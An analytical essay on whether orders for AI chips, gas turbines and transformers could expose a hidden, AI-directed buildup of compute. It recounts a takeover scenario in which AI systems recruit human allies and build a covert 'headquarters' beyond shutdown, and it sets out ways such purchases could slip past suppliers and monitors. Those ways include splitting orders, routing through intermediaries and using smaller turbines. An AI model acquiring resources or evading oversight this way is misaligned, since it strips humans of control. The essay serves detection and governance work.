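# Can suppliers' order books expose a hidden buildup directed by an AI?

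## What is the idea, and what would have to be true for it to work?

An order book is a supplier's record of the orders it has accepted, showing who bought what, for which site, and when it is due. Some people who worry about AI risk think these records could be used to catch a misaligned AI system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. If such a system tried to build up computing and power capacity in secret, it would need equipment that only a few firms make. Those firms have long waiting lists and know most of their customers, so a large order from a stranger ought to stand out.

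Suppose a company that nobody in the industry has heard of asks for 40,000 accelerators (the chips that train and run AI models) and gas turbines to power them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the figures for sizing such a request. A server holding eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 20,000 chips need more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage or cooling. Forty thousand need about 51 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes use. The company has a bank account, a lawyer and a plot of land, but no history. The sales teams may well notice that, though they would still be a long way from discovering an AI system behind the company.

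### The four goods, and why an AI would want them

The purpose of the purchase is to get accelerators, which an AI system could use to run more copies of itself, run them faster, or train a successor. A gas turbine burns natural gas to drive a generator, which lets a site's operators make their own electricity without waiting for a grid connection or explaining the project to a utility. A large power transformer converts electricity between the high voltage of long-distance lines and the lower voltages used within a site. A large site on the grid needs at least one, and a site with its own generators usually does too.

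The fourth good, an extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV) machine, prints the finest circuit patterns onto silicon, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes it. Unlike the other three, it is used to make chips rather than to provide computing, and it is useless without a vast factory around it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think the size and complexity of such a factory rule out building one covertly today, at least for frontier AI chips. A hidden buildup would therefore realistically buy chips, turbines and transformers. The EUV machine matters mainly because ASML's monopoly helps to keep chip production in few hands.

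*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, suggests why an AI that already runs on somebody's servers would want equipment of its own. Karnofsky is now at the AI company Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. In the essay, he assumes without argument that AI systems with roughly human skills are coordinating to overpower people. He estimates that training such a system might take 10^30 arithmetic operations, and that running one copy might take 10^14 operations per second. Dividing the first number by the second gives 10^16 seconds of running time, or about 300 million years. The computing power used to train one system could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year each. The copies could earn money and spend it on buying or renting more hardware, which would run more copies.

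The inputs are rough, and Karnofsky presents them as a simplified example. The part relevant to order books is the loop, in which hardware provides labour, the labour earns money, and the money buys more hardware.

People own the servers and can switch them off, which Karnofsky grants would make things harder for the AIs. He thinks they would therefore want an "AI headquarters", property under their control where they could run servers and factories without fear of shutdown. Acquiring it would be a covert AI-directed buildup, meaning that an AI system makes the decisions to acquire computing or power capacity and its role is hidden from suppliers and authorities. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) use a similar scenario as one of the two threat models in *Signals in the Noise*, though they judged in June 2026 that current systems had not fully demonstrated the abilities the scenario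 requires.

Karnofsky's essay, however, makes it harder to argue for relying on suppliers. His AIs recruit human allies instead of approaching manufacturers as unknown buyers. They give these allies valuable inventions and instructions for making money, and ask them to rent servers and acquire property. The AIs' headquarters would then officially belong to humans, and he expects that authorities could find it very hard to detect. He also describes routes that involve no equipment orders. The AIs might pretend to do useful work while using a company's servers for their own ends, or their allies might rent machines and look like any other group running quantitative trading strategies.

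### From compute governance to a claim about sellers

The idea of watching hardware comes from compute governance, the study of how governments could steer AI through the computing power it needs. Sastry and colleagues offered four reasons to prefer hardware over data or algorithms as the thing to govern:

- **Detectability.** A large cluster needs thousands of specialised chips, an industrial building and a great deal of power.
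- **Excludability.** Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm once its inventor has published it.
- **Quantifiability.** Inspectors can count chips and measure their performance.
- **Supply-chain concentration.** A very small number of firms control key steps in production, including ASML in lithography and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in fabrication.

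That alone does not show that suppliers would notice. The detectability in the list comes mostly from the finished supercomputer, with its power draw and permits, rather than from the purchase. Sastry and colleagues also did not rely on sellers to notice. One measure they explored was an international chip registry. Producers, sellers and resellers would have to report every transfer of advanced AI chips, and auditors could check the records for diversion, the movement of goods to a user or place other than the declared one. This would require a new legal duty and someone to enforce it, neither of which comes with a private order book. Their case also concerns chips and the machines that make them. Turbines and transformers are a later addition, and whether those markets work the same way needs separate evidence.

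Written out in full, the argument from order books has six premises.

1. Few firms make these goods.
2. Those firms know their customers.
3. They therefore notice a large order from a stranger.
4. Once they have noticed, they or someone they alert will inquire.
5. The inquiry reveals the real buyer.
6. Someone with the power to act does so in time.

The premise that there are few makers is well supported for chips. Two years after Sastry and colleagues, Koopmanschap and Barten still found that the supply chain runs through a handful of firms.

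"Knowing" a customer is harder to define, because it can mean two things. One is having a relationship, as a sales manager does with a utility after dealing with it for twenty years. The other is having done a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which examines who the customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the goods. A supplier can have a long relationship with a customer and still know little of what a KYC check would cover. Knowing customers through relationships makes a stranger conspicuous only where strangers are rare, and not where new companies place enormous orders every month.

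Long waiting lists help the argument. If a supplier's backlog (the orders it has accepted but not yet delivered) is years long, there are years in which to ask questions about an order before it is delivered, though nobody is obliged to ask them.

The idea depends mostly on the claim that an inquiry reveals the real buyer. Investigators are used to front companies, which buy in their own name for someone they conceal. They usually look for the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls the company, and the search ends when they find a human being. But suppose one of Karnofsky's recruited allies really does own the company, under a real name and with real money. The investigator finds the true beneficial owner, sees that every document is genuine, and closes the case. The company can still be an AI-directed buyer, one whose purchases an AI system decides, because a share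 register doesn't record who makes those decisions.

All six premises rest on the assumption that the buildup passes through a manufacturer's order book. That requires buying new equipment in bulk, not renting or stealing it. Even if every premise held, the argument wouldn't cover Karnofsky's rented servers.

### Four steps, any of which can fail

An order can expose a hidden buildup only if the supplier records it, someone recognises it as odd and reports it to a body with authority, and that body then stops the delivery or finds the equipment.

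Manufacturers already record their orders, because they need the records to schedule production and send invoices. The later steps are harder. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners from fields such as cybersecurity and nonproliferation intelligence, and list billing anomalies and patterns in computing purchases among the traces that an AI outside human control might leave. They also found that no single institution combines this financial evidence with network data and procurement records to look for such an AI. A turbine salesman who suspected a customer might call the police or a trade ministry, but neither would be collecting reports from chip sellers to check for a hidden AI buildup. The last step is to respond, but Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis ends at detection, and they list the missing response among its limitations.

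Shipping records can be excellent evidence for reconstructing what happened without having stopped the goods from arriving, as a case from nuclear arms control shows. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) quotes a finding by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear programmes. Between 2002 and 2006, Syria's atomic energy authority bought large quantities of barite, a dense mineral useful for radiation shielding. Syria told the agency that the barite was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave the end use as acid filtration. The IAEA set out this contradiction in a report it wrote after the destruction of the suspect building at Dair Alzour, which it judged very likely to have been a secret reactor. The deliveries stopped because the Syrian buyer cancelled the remainder once the building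 was gone.

The whole sequence can fail often even if each of its four steps is fairly reliable. If, to use invented numbers, each step works 90 percent of the time given that the step before it worked, the sequence works 0.9^4 of the time, or about 66 percent. At 80 percent per step, it works about 41 percent of the time. For the sequence to work 90 percent of the time, each step would need to work more than 97 percent of the time.

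A buyer who needs several goods gives the authorities several chances. The company with the 40,000 accelerators has to deal with a chip seller, a turbine maker and a transformer maker. If each gave an independent 41 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 79 percent. But the chances would not be independent, because all three sellers see the same papers and hear the same story, and all three warnings fail if no authority is set up to take their reports.

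### An order is not a building

Order books are mainly useful for tracking new chips as they leave the factory. In their study of how states could enforce an AI treaty, Koopmanschap and Barten treat this as a separate problem from locating chips that already sit in a hidden facility. People sometimes defend the order-book idea by pointing out that nobody can hide a giant data center, which may be true but concerns the second problem.

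The finished building can be detected by its power lines and heat. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, note that a site with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. It needs large transmission lines, and the work of burying them would be visible to satellites. On-site turbines could remove the need for the lines, but the waste heat would still produce a thermal signature.

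These signs are harder to spot at smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. At 10,000 H100-equivalents, a facility draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. At 1,000, it can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel. At 100, it fits in a 12-metre shipping container. The satellite evidence is thin because it comes from a single image classifier, which found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. If the operator is actively hiding the site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, a range that includes the imaginary company's 40,000 chips.

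Sales information and searches for buildings can each find what the other misses. Koopmanschap and Barten cite work by the research group Epoch AI, which traced roughly 78 percent of frontier AI chips (15.7 million of 20.2 million) to the companies that owned them. Its catalogue of data centers, which covered only large sites, located 15 percent of the chips, so knowing who bought a chip is often not enough to find it.

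The best argument for looking at orders is that they come months or years before the equipment runs, when suppliers can still stop the buildup by refusing to ship. By the time a working site is visible by satellite, the chips are already in place. In Karnofsky's scenario, a headquarters that has had time to grow might have enough allies and destructive power that governments would hesitate to attack it.

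Early warning depends on what the authorities watch. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the tracking of new chips to work even for small quantities, because the regime they describe follows every chip from the factory to a monitored facility and refuses by default any transfer outside it. This doesn't require anyone to find an order suspicious. Checking order books does, and a supplier becomes suspicious when an unfamiliar customer places a large order. If forty companies order a thousand chips each, no seller sees a large order, but a tracking system still has to account for all 40,000 chips.

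## How few makers and buyers are there, and how large must an order be to stand out?

A factory notices an order that is big enough to disrupt its production schedule, or one that comes from a new customer when it has only a few. The number of makers isn't enough to establish whether either condition holds, though people usually cite it to support the order-book idea. ASML has no competitor in EUV machines and only a handful of customers, so it would almost certainly notice a new one. Nvidia dominates accelerators almost as thoroughly, but it has many customers and reaches many of them through other companies.

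### EUV machines

EUV machines have nearly as few buyers as makers. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators depend on, as Koopmanschap and Barten note. Those four and Intel are ASML's main EUV customers. Rapidus, a Japanese start-up, joined them at the end of 2024, and its example suggests how noticeable a new buyer would be. The Japanese government has put billions of dollars into the company, and the arrival of its first machine made the news.

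ASML sells to these companies directly. Its engineers spend months assembling each machine in the customer's factory, then keep it running. The order book therefore lists sites that ASML's staff will keep visiting for years, and a buyer who quietly moved a machine elsewhere would lose the people who know how to repair it. Even an order for one machine is large, because ASML builds only a few dozen a year and each is a couple of percent of its annual output.

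A hidden buildup would buy finished chips, though, and would never have to speak to ASML.

### Large gas turbines

Three companies build most of the world's large gas turbines: GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in Japan. In August 2026 Jaffe (2026), who writes for the power-industry training company EUCI, put their backlogs at 116, 69 and 35 gigawatts (a gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts). That gives GE Vernova 53 percent of the combined backlog, Siemens Energy 31 percent and Mitsubishi 16 percent. These percentages are only a rough guide to market share because the three backlogs don't cover the same things. GE Vernova's includes slot reservations, which customers pay for to hold a future place in the factory's schedule before placing a firm order. Mitsubishi's covers only its large-frame machines, the heavy type used in big power stations.

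GE Vernova gave a total of 83 gigawatts for the end of 2025. That total has since risen to 122, and the company expects at least 130 by the end of 2026, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats* (2026).

We can also estimate from these totals how much the company builds. It has signed agreements for 52 gigawatts since January, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд на фоне роста продаж* (2026). Adding 52 to 83 gives 135, but only 122 remained at the end of September, so about 13 gigawatts must have shipped or dropped out of the backlog in nine months. At that rate, roughly 17 gigawatts a year, the backlog would take about seven years to clear. Jaffe reports delivery dates in 2031, so the company presumably expects to speed up.

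ServerNews, citing the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics, reports that GE Vernova's gas equipment has about 100 buyers in 25 countries, a fifth of them data-center operators. That is few enough for a sales director to know each one by name, and it is the best support outside EUV for the idea that an unfamiliar buyer would stand out.

An unfamiliar buyer would stand out for being new rather than for the size of its order. Dividing 122 gigawatts by 100 buyers gives an average of 1.2 gigawatts each, so a buyer powering a one-gigawatt data center is ordinary by volume. New buyers are probably not that rare either, since the total grew by 39 gigawatts in nine months and existing customers are unlikely to have ordered all of it. ServerNews also reports that GE Vernova expects its average price per kilowatt in 2026 to be almost 50 percent above the 2025 level. In that market, a newcomer who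 offers a lot of money for early delivery looks like any other buyer who is short of power.

A turbine maker with a service contract knows where the turbine is after the sale and roughly how hard it runs. Services make up $93 billion of GE Vernova's $197 billion backlog, according to ServerNews, but those figures cover the whole company, not only its gas business.

A turbine maker may not know what the electricity is for, because the buyer is often a utility or a power developer that sells the output to somebody else. If a developer orders four turbines for an industrial park and a data center later rents half the park, the order book correctly lists the developer as the buyer but doesn't show the data center.

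### Large transformers

Far more companies make large transformers. Hitachi Energy, Siemens Energy and GE Vernova are among the biggest, and South Korea has Hyosung and HD Hyundai Electric. Chinese firms such as TBEA and China XD equip China's grid and also export. If one maker turns a buyer away, the buyer can try plenty of others, in countries whose governments don't share commercial records with each other.

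Trench Group, a Berlin manufacturer that GE Vernova agreed to buy in October 2026, gives some idea of how many customers such firms have. It makes high-voltage grid components, not complete large transformers, but it sells to the same sort of buyer. Teleborsa's *GE Vernova rivede al rialzo guidance 2026 dopo solito terzo trimestre* (2026) reports that Trench's 11 factories in Europe, North America and Asia supply more than 800 utilities and data-center operators. The Daily Upside's *GE Vernova Places High-Voltage, $9 Billion Bet on Energy Equipment* reports yearly revenue of $1.4 billion and a backlog of nearly $5 billion, including some orders for the 2030s.

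Trench has about three and a half years of work on order, but with 800 customers, one more utility or data-center operator would hardly stand out. Long waiting lists and familiar customers don't always go together, though arguments for order books tend to mention them together.

When a site connects to the grid, the local utility often buys the transformer for the substation, so the maker may never learn who the real user is. The utility knows who asked for the connection and how much power they want. Its connection requests are therefore a better place to look for an unfamiliar data center than the transformer maker's order book, though a site with its own turbines may not appear in those requests.

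GE Vernova's acquisitions could make a hidden buildup slightly easier to detect. The company already makes turbines, transformers and switchgear, and it expects to complete its purchase of Trench at the end of 2027. One firm would then have records of both a site's generators and the equipment that connects them, though someone there would still have to compare the two.

### Accelerators

Nvidia is by far the largest seller of accelerators, though AMD sells rival ones and Google and Amazon design their own chips. In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia took in $115.8 billion, including $107.6 billion from data centers. If a hidden buildup needs tens of thousands of accelerators, Nvidia probably made them, but it may not have dealt with the buyer.

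NVIDIA distinguishes direct customers, which buy from it, from indirect customers, which buy from the direct customers. *Segment Information*, part of its annual report, lists distributors, server makers, graphics card makers, system integrators, cloud companies and AI developers among the direct customers. Many of these pass the chips on to someone else.

Three direct customers accounted for 14, 11 and 11 percent of Nvidia's revenue in the latest quarter, according to Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026). Together they accounted for 36 percent, or about $42 billion. Nvidia doesn't name them, and Libnanews points out that a direct buyer may be a server builder whose equipment ends up with several different companies. If so, the concentration makes an unfamiliar user harder to see, because Nvidia's order book combines a large share of the end customers into one entry, and the user's name is in the server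 builder's order book instead.

Nvidia tries to trace where its chips go. It estimates that customers in the United States and Europe were behind 76 percent of its data-center revenue from Taiwan-based customers in fiscal 2026. So it knows a good deal about its indirect customers, but it had to estimate this share because it doesn't sell to each of them directly.

Singapore shows how little a billing address can reveal about where chips are used. The country accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue from chip sales, but only 1 percent of the chips were in use there, according to 2025 statistics in The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that the vast majority of the advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore go straight to their final destinations without entering the country.

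The gap alone is not evidence of smuggling, since international companies often route all their invoices through one regional office. But anyone who sorted Nvidia's sales by billing country would overestimate the number of chips in Singapore about twentyfold and underestimate the number everywhere else. The country that receives the chips may never see the invoice. Wong said that his government knows exactly how the chips inside Singapore are deployed. His deputy, Gan Kim Yong, said "we do not have information" about activities outside the country and asked other countries to share what they know, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore has not confirmed reports of Nvidia shipment halts* (2026).

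Nvidia now sorts its revenue by where its customers have their headquarters. This is tidier, but a headquarters doesn't contain the chips either.

Unfamiliar buyers are also much more common than in the turbine market. Nvidia divides its data-center customers into hyperscalers, the handful of companies such as Amazon that run the largest clouds, and everyone else. Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of equipment in the latest quarter. The second group bought $47.5 billion, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The second group includes industrial firms, ordinary businesses and neoclouds, which are recently founded companies that buy accelerators in bulk and rent them out. Its share of data-center sales rose from 31 percent to 44 percent in a year. In August the company's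 finance chief put that share at about half, according to Estrada's *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from* (2026).

Nvidia doesn't publish how much of the $47.5 billion comes from neoclouds. It supports some of them through conditional agreements, which Libnanews puts at up to $32 billion for companies that rent out computing power. Nvidia therefore helps to create young customers with no history and enormous orders. It may well learn more about a customer from such an agreement than from an invoice.

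Nvidia's size also makes individual orders look small. Nvidia announced on its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that Amazon's cloud business would install another 2 million Nvidia chips over eight quarters, or 250,000 a quarter on average. The 40,000 accelerators that the imaginary company in the previous section wanted equal about two weeks of those installations.

Nvidia can still check some large orders. An order of about 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, was once large enough to trigger a mandatory inspection of the site by Nvidia's staff, according to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In November 2026 the media reported that Nvidia had told its partners to stop shipping servers to South-east Asia, though Singapore's government had not confirmed it. If the report is right, Nvidia can influence sales it doesn't make itself. But the partners would decide which shipments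 the instruction covers, and the largest alleged diversions in Epoch AI's tally went through a server maker's sales and a cloud company.

Nvidia also reports $390 billion in supply and capacity commitments, which is what it has agreed to buy from its own suppliers, much of it memory. This figure is not an order backlog and contains no information about Nvidia's customers.

### One site at three sizes

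How large an order has to be is easier to judge with a specific site. The following estimates cover data centers that use 10 megawatts, 100 megawatts and 1 gigawatt. They rest on rough assumptions:

- **Accelerators.** Each one needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling. An H100 server uses about 1.3 kilowatts per chip before cooling, and newer chips use more.
- **Price.** An accelerator costs $34,000. Epoch AI quotes a report that one cloud company imported at least 136,000 of them in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, which works out at about that much each.
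- **Nvidia's yearly sales.** Four times the latest quarter's data-center revenue is $430 billion.
- **Transformers.** The site connects to the grid and has one spare unit. World output is at least 500 gigawatts' worth a year, because the world adds roughly that much large-scale generating capacity and nearly all of it needs a transformer to reach the grid.
- **Turbines.** The site makes all its own power and has one spare machine. GE Vernova builds 17 gigawatts a year.

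| Site | Accelerators (share of Nvidia's yearly data-center sales) | Main transformers (share of yearly world output) | Generators (as a share of GE Vernova's yearly turbine output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 5,000, costing $170 million (0.04%) | 2 medium-sized units (under 0.01%) | 3 engines or small turbines of 5 MW (0.1%) |
| 100 MW | 50,000, costing $1.7 billion (0.4%) | 2 large units (0.05%) | 3 mid-sized turbines of 50 MW (0.9%) |
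| 1 GW | 500,000, costing $17 billion (4%) | 5 large units (0.3%) | 4 large turbines of 400 MW (9%) |

The accelerator row's figure for 10 megawatts, 5,000 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, agrees fairly well with Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of about 10,000 H100-equivalents for the same power. Epoch AI's conversions imply that one B200 counts as about two and a half H100s, so 5,000 B200s come to about 12,500 H100-equivalents.

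The price is probably the least certain figure. Nvidia's latest systems cost more than the ones in that import report, and if the true price is double, the accelerator shares double too. The gigawatt site would then be easier to spot, at 8 percent, but the small one would not, at 0.08 percent.

At **1 gigawatt**, the turbine order is the most conspicuous. Four large turbines are about a tenth of GE Vernova's annual output, and few companies outside the big three sell turbines that large, among them Doosan Enerbility in South Korea and Ansaldo Energia in Italy. The accelerators are also hard to miss. If Nvidia delivered all 500,000 in one quarter, they would make up about 15 percent of its revenue for that quarter. American accounting rules require a company to disclose any customer that provides 10 percent or more of its revenue, although not the customer's name. The same purchase would stay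 below that threshold if it were spread over a year or split among four server makers. The five transformers would be a significant order for the factory that built them but a negligible share of the world total.

At **100 megawatts**, it is harder to say whether an order would stand out. The imaginary company is roughly this size, since its 40,000 accelerators would need about 80 megawatts with current chips. The accelerators would cost around $1.4 billion, which is 3 percent of what Nvidia's customers outside the hyperscalers bought in the latest quarter. The salesperson would certainly remember the sale, but Nvidia's management would see orders like it all the time. If the company bought through a server maker, Nvidia might see only a slightly larger order from that server maker.

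A site of this size can get its generators from firms other than the big three. Baker Hughes and Caterpillar's subsidiary Solar Turbines make smaller gas turbines, and Wärtsilä, Caterpillar and others make gas engines that a buyer can install by the dozen. A buyer has to join the short list of large-turbine customers only if it wants a single machine of several hundred megawatts. Even a gigawatt site could avoid this by using twenty or more mid-sized turbines, though they would be less efficient and need more maintenance. The waiting list for large turbines already pushes buyers toward smaller machines, so the choice wouldn't look suspicious.

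At **10 megawatts**, the power equipment is ordinary. Hospitals, factories and universities buy engines and transformers of this size, often from a local dealer's stock. The accelerators cost $170 million, but Amazon's cloud business will receive that many every two days on average, so the order is too small a share of sales to stand out. It is still larger than the $120 million order that led Nvidia to send inspectors. Nvidia's business was much smaller then, but the case suggests that a fixed size threshold can catch an order that nobody would notice in the sales figures.

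For large sites, orders for EUV machines stand out most, followed by orders for large turbines, accelerators and transformers. EUV machines rank first at any site size because buying even one is conspicuous, although none of these sites needs one. The rest of the ranking changes for smaller sites. A 10-megawatt buyer can get its power equipment from dozens of makers but still needs chips designed by one company, so accelerators become its most visible purchase. Also watching turbine and transformer makers helps mainly against buildups of several hundred megawatts or more.

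### Who else sees the orders

Investors also follow these orders closely, and listed companies tell them a lot about volumes. GE Vernova announces how many gigawatts it has signed each quarter and names some of the countries, which in the second quarter included the United States, Brazil and Qatar.

They learn much less about the buyers. ServerNews mentions two recent GE Vernova customers for data-center power equipment, but describes each only as a hyperscaler. Nvidia's accounts also leave customers unnamed. They attribute 16 percent of revenue in the quarter to July to one direct customer, and 16, 15 and 13 percent of half-year revenue to three. EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026) points out that a reader can't tell whether the quarter's largest customer was one of those three. These numbers can help an investor judge whether demand is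 real, but they are not much use to somebody looking for an unfamiliar company.

Industry trackers get closer to individual orders. McCoy Power Reports compiles turbine orders across the industry, and manufacturers quote its figures when they describe their market shares. A tracker like this could notice a new buyer that had split its purchases among several turbine makers, each of which would see only its own sales. But its subscribers mostly want to know which manufacturer won the contract, so it has little reason to find out who is behind the customer.

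Customs-data firms sell searchable copies of shipping records, which are more useful for tracking heavy equipment than chips. Turbines and large transformers cross oceans by ship, and American sea-cargo manifests are public unless the importer asks for confidentiality. Accelerators are light for their price and usually travel by air, and American air-cargo manifests are not public. The name on a record may also belong to a freight forwarder. Equipment that a domestic factory delivers by road or rail leaves no customs record. Singapore's import records would show the few chips that arrived there but almost none of the sales counted in Nvidia's old billing figures.

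## What does a supplier check before it sells, and does a new buyer still look odd?

Outsiders see only a name and a quantity on an order, but the supplier's staff talk to the buyer for months or years, so they are much more likely to notice something strange. However, they mostly ask about things that could cost their employer money, such as whether the customer can pay and whether the site will be ready when the equipment arrives. They could learn a great deal about the imaginary company with its 40,000 accelerators without having a reason to ask who makes its decisions.

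### Ordering a gas turbine

A supplier's first conversations with a buyer can be searching. Joel Link, head of development at the American power developer Tenaska, told a conference in June 2025 that the three big turbine makers had spent days going through his company's projects line by line. Link, whose remarks appear in Norton Rose Fulbright's *The Shift Back to Gas* (2025), said the world's factories make only 120 to 130 of the most advanced turbines a year. The makers wanted to know which projects would go ahead, even though Tenaska was no stranger to them, having developed power plants since the 1980s.

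Suppliers have good reason to check their buyers, because a maker that expands its factory to meet inflated orders can end up with a lot of idle machinery. Around 2000, American developers ordered far more turbines than they needed, and a guest on a Latitude Media podcast thinks at least half of that volume was "artificial".

Next, the customer pays for a slot reservation. At a March conference, GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said customers often put down 20 to 25 percent of the turbine contract before they have hired a construction contractor or arranged a fuel supply (GE Vernova, 2026). He said those building data centers may not even have chosen a site.

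Strazik also said that a combined-cycle plant (one that adds a steam turbine driven by waste heat) costs $2,500 to $3,000 per kilowatt, and that his company's equipment makes up about a third of that. On those figures, the deposit for a one-gigawatt plant would be between $170 million and $250 million. Link's figure was much lower, about $25 million for a 750-megawatt unit, so either deposits rose quickly or the two men were counting different payments. Even at Strazik's rate, the imaginary company would need only $25 million to $38 million up front for three 50-megawatt turbines, compared with about $1.4 billion for its accelerators.

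At this point the maker knows who is paying, how many machines they want and roughly when. It may not learn much more until the reservation becomes a firm order. Strazik expects that to take 6 to 18 months, and Siemens Energy aims for an average of 6 to 12, according to S&P Global.

The supplier asks harder questions before it accepts a firm order. On a July earnings call transcribed by GE Vernova (2026), Strazik said that nothing enters the order book without a "firm pathway" to the schedule, including gas pipelines and a construction contractor. The company wants delivery dates it can rely on, and a turbine is no use until the site is ready for it. In July it had 53 gigawatts in firm orders and 63 gigawatts in slot reservations, so a search of only the order book would miss more than half of the turbine capacity that customers had already paid to secure.

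A buyer who can't answer these questions may lose money. In Siemens Energy's *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), chief executive Christian Bruch described reservation payments of 10 to 20 percent that customers forfeit if they don't buy the turbine. Such payments would deter a covert buyer only if it had no real site.

The contractor also gets to know the project. Link named only five American firms that could build a large gas plant, and finding one was his biggest worry. A contractor's staff spend years on the site, so in some ways they are better placed than the turbine maker to notice something odd. But a 100-megawatt plant made of smaller turbines is easier to build, and many more contractors could do it.

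The maker also cares whether a customer has permits, mainly because a customer without them may delay delivery. An American gas plant normally needs an air-pollution permit, and the application is a public document. But suppliers don't reliably enforce this requirement. In Memphis, Elon Musk's AI company xAI ran gas turbines for about a year before the county health department gave it a permit in July 2025. xAI argued that temporary turbines didn't need one. An environmental group flew over with a thermal camera and counted 33 turbines running.

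The maker usually learns the delivery address because large turbines are awkward to move. Six mid-sized Siemens Energy turbines for a project in Texas needed a crane that could lift more than 160 tons, and bringing all the equipment to the site took over 400 truckloads, according to Fermi America (2026). The delivery address may be a warehouse, however. Once on site, a large turbine can take another 18 months to be ready to run, while an aeroderivative turbine, a smaller type based on an aircraft engine, may take six.

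After that, the maker can monitor the machine for decades. If a turbine shuts down or vibrates, the customer's control room often calls GE Vernova's diagnostic center in South Carolina. The company's largest turbines need a major overhaul about every four years if they run continuously. Its engineers also talk with the biggest cloud companies about how those companies want to run their data centers, because the turbines have to follow changes in power demand.

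A site's power demand can reveal what it is doing. In Power Magazine's *The POWER Interview* (2025), Peter Sawicki of Mitsubishi Power pointed out that some large language models can suddenly drop a lot of electrical load. This would surprise a service engineer if the customer had claimed to be running a cement works, but not if it had said it was running an AI data center.

### Ordering a batch of accelerators

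The Japanese neocloud DataSection plans to buy 587 servers containing 4,696 of Nvidia's B200 chips, according to Telecompaper's *DataSection to deploy 4,696 Nvidia B200 GPUs at Thailand AI data centre*. The Taiwanese firm ASRock Rack will supply the servers for a data center near Bangkok, where they will serve a customer based in the United States. At $34,000 per chip, the order is worth about $160 million. ASRock Rack's order book need only contain DataSection's name and the address in Thailand, not the US customer's name.

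The server maker first checks whether the customer can pay. It has to pay for the chips itself, and if the customer then fails to pay, it is left with expensive hardware that loses value every month. It can look at the customer's accounts, ask for a bank guarantee or insure the debt. A lender financing the purchase will do its own checks, and will probably want to see contracts with the people who will rent the chips. But a customer who pays the full price in advance needs no lender and gives the seller little financial reason to check its accounts.

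Sellers also ask about the site. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said on an earnings call in February 2024, when the company's chips were very scarce, that it tried to allocate them fairly and saw no point in allocating any to a data center that wasn't ready. The server maker needs to know how much power and cooling the building has, and many of the newest systems need liquid cooling. Its engineers may see floor plans and an electrical design. They would find out whether the imaginary company had really built somewhere to put its 40,000 chips, but they have no commercial reason to ask what it will run on them.

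Servers are much less conspicuous to deliver than turbines. DataSection's 587 servers would fit in a few dozen lorries at most, and the customer can have them running within weeks. It can install them itself or hire a contractor, so the server maker doesn't have to send anyone.

A seller may also learn where its hardware is from warranty returns, since large clusters break down often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. At the same rate, 40,000 chips would cause about ten interruptions a day, although a restart often fixes the problem. If the customer sends a part back, the server maker can use the serial number to identify the original order, and the return address is a clue to where the rest of that order is now.

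But a covert buyer could buy spare servers and never make a warranty claim. This is much less attractive for a large turbine, which needs specialised parts and overhauls throughout its life. A seller of accelerators may learn nothing more after delivery. Export-control law requires some sellers to ask further questions, but ordinary commercial prudence doesn't require them to.

### Does scarcity make sellers choosier?

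There is a reasonable argument that a new buyer still looks odd. A maker with more customers than turbines can pick the ones it trusts, and several executives say they do roughly this. Sawicki said in March 2025 that Mitsubishi Power was focusing on its core customers, mainly utilities that had bought from it repeatedly over the years. Bruch stressed Siemens Energy's long relationships with its customers and said it wasn't trying to squeeze them for short-term profit.

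Siemens Energy also limits how much it sells to data centers. They accounted for about 20 percent of the gas-turbine capacity customers ordered in the quarter Bruch was discussing, slightly less than in the quarter before, and he said the company was deliberately seeking a balance. It aims to keep the share at around 25 percent, according to Energy Connects' *Siemens Energy Sees Data Centers Driving Demand Into 2030s*. To do that, it has to find out which turbines are for data centers, which a maker doesn't strictly need to know to get paid.

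This makes it harder for the imaginary company to buy turbines, since it would compete with firms like Amazon for a limited number. But a maker that prefers an established customer just turns the new one down. It has no reason to suspect the new buyer, and would have nobody to tell if it did. The buyer can then try another maker or buy smaller machines, as many honest companies do.

The opposite argument is that sellers want unknown buyers who have cash. Changes in working capital added $6.4 billion to GE Vernova's cash flow in the second quarter of 2026, mainly because customers made larger down payments. The company says these payments are funding the expansion of its gas-turbine factories. In October it raised its forecast of free cash flow for the year to between $16 billion and $17 billion, Teleborsa reports, up from at most $12.5 billion in July.

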